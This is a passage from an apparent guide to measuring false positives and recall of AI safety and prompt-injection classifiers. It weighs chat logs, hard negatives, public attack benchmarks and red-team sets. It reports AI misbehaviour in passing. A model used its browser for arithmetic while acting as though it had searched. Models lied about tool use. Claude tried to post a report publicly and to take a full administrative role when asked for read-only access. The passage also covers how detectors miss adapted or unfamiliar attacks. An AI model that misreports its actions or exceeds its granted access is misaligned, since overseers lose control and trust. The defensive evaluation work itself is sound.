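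From April 2023 to May 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran a free chatbot, powered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anyone could use it without an account after agreeing that the chats might be published. Zhao and colleagues believe that most users worked in or around IT, that others came through links on Reddit, and that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that required registration. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from April to August 2023 on a site where visitors could try and compare 25 models. They describe most visitors as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls these conversations evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts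 are concentrated near the start of them.

The two logs' contents differ accordingly. In a sample of English conversations from WildChat, 62% of opening prompts were requests for help with writing and 7% were about coding, whereas most of the questions Zheng and colleagues sampled from LMSYS-Chat-1M concerned coding and software. The average user message in WildChat is about four times as long as in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing both logs, reports a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A chemical-weapons classifier could therefore have quite different false-positive rates on the two logs, each correct for its own population.

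Both logs contain some harmful messages. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, mostly for sexual content, and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A second tool, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of the WildChat messages, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool alone misses many toxic messages.

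A team that treats such a log as harmless will overestimate its classifier's false-positive rate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and the classifier flags 450 of those and 95 of the 9,500 harmless ones. Its true false-positive rate is 1%, but the team would count all 545 flags as errors and report 5.45%. Removing everything that another moderation tool flags can make the estimate too low, because that tool will also discard harmless messages that look suspicious, and the new classifier is most likely to get these wrong. Keeping the whole log and having people read the 545 flagged messages is safer. After they remove the 450 harmful ones, 95 of the remaining 9,550 messages are flagged, a rate of about 1%. Nobody has to read the 9,455 unflagged messages, because the 50 harmful ones among them barely change the denominator.

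This problem depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. WildChat contains a lot of sexual content but few requests for nerve agents, so a team testing a chemical-weapons classifier can start by assuming that nearly all of its flags are false.

Repeated messages can also distort the result. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of one jailbreak prompt by only 211 users. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, two of the twenty topic clusters contained many near-identical messages built from a single template. Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted these messages in bulk. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless template, that one mistake can be counted hundreds of times.

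Both logs are now more than two years old. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but a team that used only its most recent year would test its classifier partly on automated traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in the daily number of conversations and addresses toward the end of the dataset. Its analysis uses only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity that did not come from people chatting.

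### Social-media text as a substitute for chat

Before chat logs existed, developers trained and tested toxicity detectors mostly on comments and posts. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) checked how well such detectors worked on messages to an AI. They sampled opening messages that users sent to the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. A moderation tool first set aside the messages it scored as very unlikely to be toxic, and four researchers labelled the rest. The finished set has 10,166 messages, 7.1% of them toxic.

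| Detector | Share of toxic messages caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| Perspective | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 75.9% |

Three of the four classifiers missed most of the toxic messages. HateBERT caught more than three quarters of them, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic, compared with 7.1% of the whole set, so a flagged message was slightly less likely to be toxic than one picked at random. Lin and colleagues point out that people on social media state their views directly, while people using a chatbot ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can look friendly.

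They also trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat messages. The version trained on ToxicChat caught 68.7% of the toxic messages, and 75.9% of its flags were correct. A version trained on a mixture of six older datasets caught 37.2%, and about half of its flags were correct. Two of the six datasets, each used alone, gave a better balance of precision and recall than the mixture. One was ConvAbuse, which was already closer to chat because it contains abuse that people had directed at earlier conversational systems.

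These detectors are old and small, and a classifier built on a current language model will probably transfer better. But the experiment shows that even a large amount of the wrong kind of data may not help, since some of the older datasets were ten times the size of ToxicChat. Similarly, a detector's low false-positive rate on forum comments would be weak evidence of a low rate on a chatbot, because harmless messages differ between the two settings as much as toxic ones do.

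### Generated conversations

Language models can produce as many harmless prompts as a team wants, in any language and on any subject, so they are useful when no log of real traffic exists. Because the prompts are generated on request, they contain only what somebody thought to ask for.

Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.01% of the prompts in Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 model-written prompts, compared with 6.05% of the user messages in WildChat. The gap can't be used to estimate false positives, because part of it exists only because WildChat contains more harmful requests. Alpaca's prompts are also all in English, consist of a single turn and average about 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while WildChat's user messages average nearly 300. Real users fail to say what they want, switch languages in the middle of a message and change topics.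 A classifier that reads whole conversations has to handle ones like a WildChat conversation in which the user asks whether it is wrong to feel depressed and then requests code for splitting a bill.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI asked a model to judge whether a session came from an evaluation or from ordinary traffic. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the sessions from conventional evaluations as tests, and mislabelled only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. A team with even a few hundred real messages can run a similar check by mixing them with its generated ones and asking a model to separate the two. If the model separates them almost perfectly, the generated set differs systematically from real use, and the classifier may respond to the same difference. If the model fails to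 separate them, that is weaker evidence that the two sets are alike, because the model may have missed a difference that affects the classifier.

Generated prompts are especially risky test items when the classifier was trained on prompts generated the same way. Anthropic trained its classifiers largely on synthetic conversations that followed a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Testing them only on more such conversations would have measured how well they had learned the list. Anthropic's test on Claude.ai traffic could reveal harmless subjects missing from the list.

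### Hard negatives

Classifiers often learn to react to particular words. Hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones, test for this. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a computer process. They designed it to test whether chatbots refuse too much, but a team can also run its questions through a classifier.

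NotInject, described in *InjecGuard* (2024), does the same for prompt-injection detectors. Its developers compared a collection of known injections with a collection of ordinary prompts and picked out words that were much more common in the injections. They removed words that had nothing to do with attacks, then had language models write harmless sentences around the remaining trigger words. The set has 339 sentences, divided equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

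Comparing the three groups shows whether extra trigger words cause extra mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for several general safety classifiers. Granite flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three, an increase from 1.77% to 10.62%. Qwen3Guard went from none to 4, and WildGuard from 1 to 3. Neither ShieldGemma nor LLaDA-Guard, the model that the paper introduces, flagged any of the 339 sentences. With so few sentences in each group, one extra flag moves the rate by almost a percentage point, so only Granite's increase is large enough to be of much interest. A classifier that rarely flags anything can easily avoid mistakes on these sentences, so readers also need to see its recall.

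Results on hard negatives help a team find and fix a fault, but they do not estimate the false-positive rate in deployment, because nobody knows what share of a product's traffic will look like NotInject. If a team adds NotInject sentences to a sample of ordinary messages and reports a single false-positive rate, it can raise or lower that rate by changing how many it adds. The trigger words also come from attacks already in circulation, so the set may miss words that cause false positives in a newer detector.

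The labels also need care, because a prompt written to be harmless but close to the boundary can turn out to be harmful. Anthropic generated questions about dangerous subjects that were meant to be harmless, to balance the attacks in its training data. It later dropped them from the chemical-weapons classifiers' training data because they were too similar to the forbidden ones. When a classifier flags such a prompt, the team has to decide whether the classifier or the label is wrong.

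### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Few developers have published forecasts made from proxy traffic alongside the results after launch. Williams and colleagues did so for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They forecast how often a new model would misbehave rather than how precise a classifier would be, but they had to solve the same sampling problem.

The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from conversations with the model already in service. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A grading model with fixed instructions then counts how often each known kind occurs, and its share of the simulated replies becomes the forecast. After release, the same grading model examines real conversations with the new model.

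The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or unhealthy content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing facts and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, before the release. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the forecasts were still blind. The results for the earlier releases are retrospective.

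The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the content categories that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases belong to the blind forecast, and the simulation got all four right. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were in the extremism category, where no model had answered them unsafely, so the test gave no direction. Across all the categories it tracked, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

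The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not better overall on the score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the 9 where the rate had changed less. A simulation adds its own errors, so it is most useful when the rates have changed.

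Its worst error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a much closer forecast. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real traffic inside the simulation and compared its behavior there with its behavior in deployment. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

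The researchers then replaced OpenAI's traffic with 100,000 random WildChat conversations for each of three models. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. With an error that large, if the forecast were 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate would typically be about 4 or about 24. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, better than chance but well below what a team would want for a launch decision.

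WildChat may have been an unusually good substitute here because its users were talking to OpenAI's models, and the forecasts were about later OpenAI models in a similar chat product. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies, and that agents need a separate test.

### Applying the method to a classifier

The method is simpler for an input classifier, because no model has to write a reply. The team can run the classifier on old conversations up to a randomly chosen message and count the flags. This mostly removes the errors that arise when a simulated environment differs from the real one, provided the classifier receives the same system instructions and attached files as it will once deployed.

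To test an output classifier, the team has to generate new replies, as Williams and colleagues did, because the old ones came from another model with a different style and refusal patterns. For an action classifier, the team must also simulate the results of commands so that an unreleased agent doesn't touch live systems. In the Codex sessions, a second model simulated the tools' responses. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the same moment, a database of past responses and read-only network services. A third model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the second model had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most outside evaluators have neither the sessions nor the stored code, so they could not repeat this.

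Someone has to grade the flags before precision can be calculated. Williams and colleagues used the same model as grader before and after release, so a consistent mistake by the grader would have affected both numbers and left the forecast looking accurate. A classifier team can avoid this more easily by having people grade the flags. If its classifier flags 0.4% of 100,000 old conversations, people can read all 400 and calculate its precision on the old traffic.

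A team can adopt two of the study's practices. It can write down its forecast before launch and keep the measuring procedure fixed, so that nobody can adjust either after seeing the outcome. It should also state a naive forecast, such as the flag rate of the classifier now in service. The study gives a reason to prefer recent conversations, because misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models.

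The simulation does not capture how users react to the classifier. It produces a single reply and stops, whereas a user whose message the classifier blocks may rephrase it, complain or leave. Old logs do not contain those later messages.

A company launching its first product can use only part of this method. It can run its classifier on a random sample from a public log, have its own model write the replies, and compare two versions of the classifier on the same conversations. But it has no previous rate to use as a naive forecast, which was the forecast OpenAI found hardest to beat. It also should not quote the factor of 2.44 as its margin of error, because that figure describes misbehaviour by chat models and nobody has measured the equivalent for classifiers.

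### A procedure for the harmless side of the test

The following steps assume that a team has a classifier, a description of the product and access to some of the sources above.

1. **Divide the expected traffic into strata.** A stratum is a group of requests for which the false-positive rate may differ from the rest. Subject matter is the obvious division, with separate strata for work that comes close to what the classifier blocks. Language, length of conversation and the presence of files are others. The team should ask prospective customers what they will use the product for, because its own guesses will reflect its own work.
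2. **Fill each stratum from the closest source available.** Record the source and date of every item. Limit the number of items from any one user or template.
3. **Set quotas by what the test needs to measure.** A stratum that makes up 3% of traffic may need as many items as one that makes up 60%, since a handful of items cannot show whether its rate is 5% or 20%.
4. **Choose the threshold on one part of the corpus and report results on another.** Keep near-copies in the same part, as Shire and Kim did.
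5. **Read every flag.** Set aside the items that turn out to be harmful, and record the cases where readers disagree.
6. **Weight the results by each stratum's expected share of traffic.** Publish the shares.

Suppose a company is about to launch a science assistant for universities, protected by a chemical-weapons classifier. The figures are invented.

| Stratum | Expected share of harmless traffic | Items tested | False positives | Rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
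|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and administration | 60% | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Coding and data analysis | 25% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Undergraduate chemistry | 12% | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 0.18% |
| Research chemistry | 3% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0.60% |
| All strata, weighted | 100% | 5,000 | 221 | | 0.95% |

Weighted by expected traffic, the rate is 0.95%. Dividing 221 by 5,000 would instead give 4.4%, which reflects the quotas. Research chemists account for almost two thirds of the weighted rate. If they made up 6% of the traffic instead of 3%, with a matching reduction in writing and administration, the rate would be about 1.5%. The company may also decide that a product that blocks one research question in five is not ready for chemists, whatever the overall rate.

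The team should report hard negatives in a separate table, without weights, because it has no basis for assigning them a share of traffic. Each set should have its own row showing the number of items and the number flagged.

The last item is a list of the user groups with no requests in the corpus. Each entry should include the group's name, the reason its requests are missing, and whether the classifier would probably flag them more or less often than average. For the university assistant, one entry might read, "We found no logs from hospital pharmacists that we were allowed to use. We expect more false positives for this group because they ask about toxic doses." Another might cover students who write in Arabic and note that the effect on their flag rate is unknown.

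## Building the attack set and testing whether recall carries over

To measure recall, a team also needs harmful items. Logs from an earlier product may contain some, but not the attacks people will write once they see the new product. The team therefore has to assemble an attack set from other sources, and recall on such a set is usually higher than recall after deployment.

Public attack sets are the quickest to obtain. *When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, collects 18 datasets, including 520 direct requests for harmful help (AdvBench), 1,054 tool responses containing an attacker's instruction (InjecAgent) and 9,998 emails from a prompt-injection contest (LLMail-Inject). A set's size is a poor guide to its variety. BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code, has only 250 attack strings, but inserting each into many documents produces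 tens of thousands of test items. Developers may also have trained their classifiers on any public set.

A team can write new attacks to fit its own product and list of forbidden subjects, and no classifier can have trained on them before the team releases them. But the writers can only include attacks they think of, and they may favour those they expect to succeed.

Red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, find weaknesses that the team overlooked, but they often hand over only the attacks that succeeded. The current classifier missed all of these, so its recall on them is zero by construction. Such a set can show whether a later version has fixed the weaknesses, but it cannot be used to estimate recall. That requires the red-teamers to log every attempt, including those that failed.

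Recorded incidents are closest to real harm. Anthropic describes three that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. Both make good test cases for later versions, but they can't be used to estimate the recall of the classifier that caught them, because the company knows of them through that classifier's flags. Incidents that users or auditors discovered independently are more useful for estimating recall.

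### Shortcuts that identify the dataset

Many public datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can learn to label items correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, without recognising attacks. Fomin measured how much this might inflate published results.

The collection has about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Fomin ran each sample through a language model, recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the user's message, and trained a logistic regression on them. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles all the samples, trains on four fifths, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every sample has been tested, so each dataset supplies both training and test items. This produced an AUROC of 0.996 with activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

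Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. The AUROC over all the held-out predictions was 0.912, meaning that a random attack scored below a random harmless item in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%. The gap was 8.0 points with Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 with Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 with Qwen-3.5-2B.

The pooled figure combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged a small set of password attacks into a much larger set). Differences in scale among those scores may account for part of the drop, but accuracy also fell on individual datasets. The table covers the six datasets with official test splits, and its two columns use different samples of each.

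| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

Every item in Mosscap is an attempt to extract a password, so accuracy on it equals recall. Fomin placed the same system instruction, about guarding a secret password, before every item. A classifier trained on part of Mosscap could learn to recognise that instruction. On Enron, which consists of ordinary business email, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A team that ignores the source of its test items can therefore underestimate both missed attacks and false positives.

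The datasets are certainly easy to tell apart. A separate classifier named the correct dataset for 89.1% of samples from the same activations. Fomin also looked for individual features that depend on one dataset. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many more specific features, supplied the inputs for a second set of classifiers. For each feature *j*, Fomin compared its weight in the full classifier, *w*(*j*), with its weight when dataset *i* was missing, and took the lowest ratio:

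retention of feature *j* = the minimum over *i* of [weight of *j* without dataset *i*] / *w*(*j*)

A feature with retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share of shortcuts on Llama from 14% to 56%.

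These features probably do not explain the whole gap. Removing the 14 from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The gap also appears across five datasets that mix attacks with harmless items, where knowing the source is not enough to determine the label. Accuracy on these datasets fell by 12.5 points on average. They can still contain patterns of their own, such as a template that all their attacks follow.

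Fomin tried seven remedies, and none came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in the held-out result, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier if a second model can tell which dataset an item came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
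| Balance harmful and harmless items within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Switch off the 22 shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, is the most informative. It raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify the dataset therefore seem to also carry information about whether an item is an attack. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, so a better version of one might work better.

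Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overestimate how well recall carries over if two datasets resemble each other. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful help. The classifiers caught 71.1% of these requests when only one of the two datasets was held out, but 44.6% when both were. The method also requires retraining the classifier once per dataset. A team that buys a finished classifier cannot do this, so it has to look for test data from sources the developer did not use.

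### Public prompts and new ones

A simpler test is to compare a classifier's accuracy on public prompts with its accuracy on newly written ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The accuracy of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% on the public prompts to 24.1% on the new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer on the public prompts, had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that the classifiers may have been trained on the public prompts, but does not claim to have proved it.

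Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the different proportions of harmless prompts in the two sets. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. Young also reports each classifier's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts over the whole collection. Since only ten of the new prompts were harmless, these figures determine recall on each set to within a few points.

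| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50–51% | 46–53% |

Nemotron's recall fell between 22 and 31 points, much less than the 41-point fall in accuracy. Qwen3Guard's recall fell more than 50 points, which the mixture cannot explain.

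The new prompts were also harder. One of Young's public examples asks for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. In a new one, someone claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database, which a real employee might also ask. Across all the classifiers, the miss rate was 87.3% on harmful prompts with a business framing. On JailbreakBench, a public set of mostly blunt requests, it was between 7.8% and 24.4%, depending on the category.

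The classifiers missed 45.9% of a public collection of jailbreaks that users had circulated in 2022 and 2023. If familiarity were the main cause of the fall in recall, they should have done well on all the old public material. The result suggests that difficulty accounts for a good part of the fall, although it does not rule out contamination. Young, who wrote the new prompts, acknowledges a possible bias toward styles expected to succeed.

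The gap is only meaningful alongside recall and the false-positive rate, because a classifier that flagged half of all prompts at random would show no gap. Granite's small gap may reflect better generalisation, which Young recommends as the main basis for judging classifiers, but Granite also flagged about a third of the harmless prompts.

A team can separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty by varying one at a time. It could write new prompts as blunt as the public ones, and reword public prompts in the professional style of Young's prompts. If recall on the new blunt prompts matches recall on the old ones, familiarity matters little. If it drops, the classifier has probably learned the public prompts or something peculiar to them. Comparing recall on the public prompts before and after rewording shows how much the professional framing lowers recall when the underlying request is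 old.

### Overlap between training and test attacks

When a developer publishes its training data, an evaluator can search it for the test items. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors and found only two with enough public training data to check. One was PIGuard, which caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections at a 1% false-positive rate, the best result of any detector on that benchmark.

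PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. BIPIA divides its attack strings into 125 for training and 125 for testing. Liu found 71 of the training strings in PIGuard's data and none of the test strings. The data also included about 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. Liu searched only for exact copies, so the true overlap may be larger.

The 95.1% excludes attacks that PIGuard could have memorised, because Liu used only the test half. Including the training half would have raised it by less than three points, to 97.9%. But both halves come from the same generator and sit in the same kinds of document, so a detector trained on one half has learned a great deal about the other. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks from different developers, PIGuard caught 2.1% of attacks.

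A second comparison tests whether training on the attack text itself helps. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, as short standalone prompts. Liu put all 62 inside simulated tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of the others. Only nine instructions were absent from the training data, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that training on the text helped. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. This conclusion is based on two detectors and may not hold for classifiers built on larger models.

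The evaluator therefore has to separate the sources as well as search for copies. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with separate sources by assigning whole datasets to either training or testing. They even used separate lists of phrases for introducing an injected instruction, ten for training and eleven for testing. They also checked, as far as they could, that three rival developers had not trained on the test data.

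Under these conditions, Meta's PromptGuard detector caught 12.8% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the 71% Meta had reported at the same rate on its own evaluation. InjecGuard caught 20.4%. According to Liu, InjecGuard and PIGuard give the same scores on every input tried, so they appear to be one detector, with a recall of 95.1%, 20.4% or 2.1% at the same false-positive rate, depending on the benchmark.

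Jacob and colleagues' own detector, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, caught 94.8%. This is better evidence than a random split would provide, but the training and test sets use the same four strategies for attaching an injection to a harmless task. The detector may have learned those strategies, so the result does not show how well it would do on a different one.

### Thresholds chosen on the wrong data

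Papers often report recall at a 1% false-positive rate using the threshold that gives that rate on the test set itself. A launched product has to use a threshold chosen earlier, on other data. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they should have set their threshold on validation data, and recommend that later work do so.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change the false-positive rate. PromptGuard's scores cluster near 1. On the PromptShield test data, a threshold of 0.999 gave a false-positive rate of 1.80%, and lowering that rate to 1.03% required a threshold of 0.99988. If harmless traffic scored very slightly higher than the test items did, the false-positive rate could almost double.

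In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda chose thresholds on validation data and froze them before testing on unseen sources. For a DeBERTa classifier, macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items, fell from 0.93 on familiar sources to 0.75 on a combination of HarmBench and harmless instructions. The frozen threshold explains only part of this drop. When they chose a separate threshold for each set to give a 1% false-positive rate, recall still fell from 74% to 34%, so the classifier was also worse at ranking attacks above harmless prompts on the unseen sources. Their validation set had only 41 harmless prompts, too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, since one false alarm among 41 is 2.4%.

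In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on 47,611 prompts held out from all tuning. The systems were Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to give reliable probabilities; the two versions of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's later detectors; and GPT-5.5, used as a judge with instructions to estimate the chance of an attack.

| System | Recall at the default threshold of 0.5 | False-positive rate at 0.5 | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
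|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 35.1% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 6.8% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 9.2% | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 82.9% | 13.0% | 8.4% |

The default threshold did not carry over well. At that threshold, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the attacks, so a flag from either was slight evidence that a prompt was harmless. Yet the larger version's AUROC was 0.757, well above chance.

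The last column shows a different problem: no threshold would have made these systems useful at that false-positive rate on this test set. Lan and colleagues read the figures from the test set's own curve, which gives each system the best threshold it could have had, and recall was still only 0.9% to 12.5%. However, the test set is unusual, and a different mixture could give very different figures. Attacks make up 88% of it, BIPIA supplies 86% of the attacks, and nearly all the harmless prompts come from PIDS-Bench, which includes many designed to look suspicious.

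Rescaling the scores did not help. Lan and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's log-odds by a positive constant fitted on separate data. This made Prompt Guard's probabilities less extreme but left their order and every decision at the 0.5 threshold unchanged. A probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when its log-odds are above zero, and dividing by a positive constant never changes the sign.

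When a language model acts as judge, the wording of its instructions affects recall and the false-positive rate, much as a threshold does. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the same question, and its recall on injections hidden in documents and tool outputs ranged from 11.0% to 93.0%, with false-positive rates from 0.5% to 18.9%. A team that tries several wordings on the test set and reports the best result makes the same mistake as a team that picks its threshold on the test set.

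### Attackers who respond to the classifier

All the attacks described so far are static, meaning that their writers did not revise them in response to the classifier under test, whereas real attackers can. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Holding out datasets does not test for this, because held-out attacks, though new to the classifier, were still written without knowledge of it.

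Liu accordingly calls static detection rates upper bounds. This is right for attackers who target the classifier, since they can always fall back on a static attack that works. The bound need not hold for all harmful traffic, because many people will paste in an old jailbreak without knowing that a classifier exists, and recall on their traffic could be higher than on a test set of carefully chosen difficult attacks. Before launch, nobody knows what share of harmful traffic will come from each group. If a launch decision depends on stopping determined attackers, the team should treat static recall as optimistic and also commission adaptive testing.

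### What a private set can still measure

Recall on an attack set can still be useful, because a team often needs to know only whether a change made the classifier better. The team can test that with attacks the developers have never seen, even if those attacks do not represent real traffic.

In a two-week pilot test of Claude Code's action classifier, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, covering data theft, safety-related threats and a broader range of failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic then revised the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic.

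Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% over the shared and held-out attacks together. The shared attacks could have improved the total simply because Anthropic had worked on them. The held-out results, in which the new version caught about half of the earlier misses and missed about 2% of the earlier catches, are stronger evidence. They imply that

new miss rate = 0.5 × old miss rate + 0.02 × (1 − old miss rate)

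If the old miss rate on the held-out set was also 12%, the new one is about 7.8%. That is still a clear improvement, and Anthropic could not have tuned against these attacks.

By the same formula, the improvement may not carry over to every kind of attack. If the old version missed less than about 4% of another kind, and the two proportions stayed the same, the revision would create more misses than it removed. Anthropic also doesn't report how the revision affected false positives, and a classifier can reduce its misses just by flagging more.

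Apollo's private set also shares a limitation with BIPIA's test half. If Apollo made the shared and held-out attacks by the same methods, success on the held-out attacks shows that Anthropic fixed more than the examples it received, but not that the fix works on attacks from somebody else. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real miss rate could be lower or higher, since real overreach by an agent may be easier to catch than Apollo's attacks, or it may be subtler.

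### A procedure for the harmful side of the test

These steps apply once a team has collected its attacks and recorded the source, date and method of each.

1. Remove near-duplicates, both within the attack set and between it and any training data. Compare texts after removing differences in spacing and capital letters, then use a text-similarity model to find paraphrases. Group items that share an attack string or template, and keep each group on one side of the split. Apply the same check to the harmless items. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of samples had an exact copy in another dataset, and all of these were harmless prompts.

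2. Hold out whole sources. A team that trains its own classifier can leave out one dataset at a time, and should also leave out together any datasets made by similar methods. A team that buys a classifier should ask the developer for a list of training sources. If the developer will not provide one, the team should assume that the classifier has seen every public attack set older than its release.

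3. Fix the threshold before scoring the attacks. Choose it on harmless items that will not appear in the test, with enough of them for the false-positive budget: a 1% budget on 2,000 items allows 20 false alarms, which is a workable number. Fix any instructions to a language-model judge at the same time. Then report recall together with the false-positive rate that the threshold produces on the test items, even if it misses the target.

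4. Keep a private set, preferably written by people outside the team. They should run the tests themselves and return totals by kind of attack, without the items. Every result that the developers act on reveals something about the set, so it needs fresh attacks from time to time. Once the developers have seen an attack, move it to the fixed offline tests.

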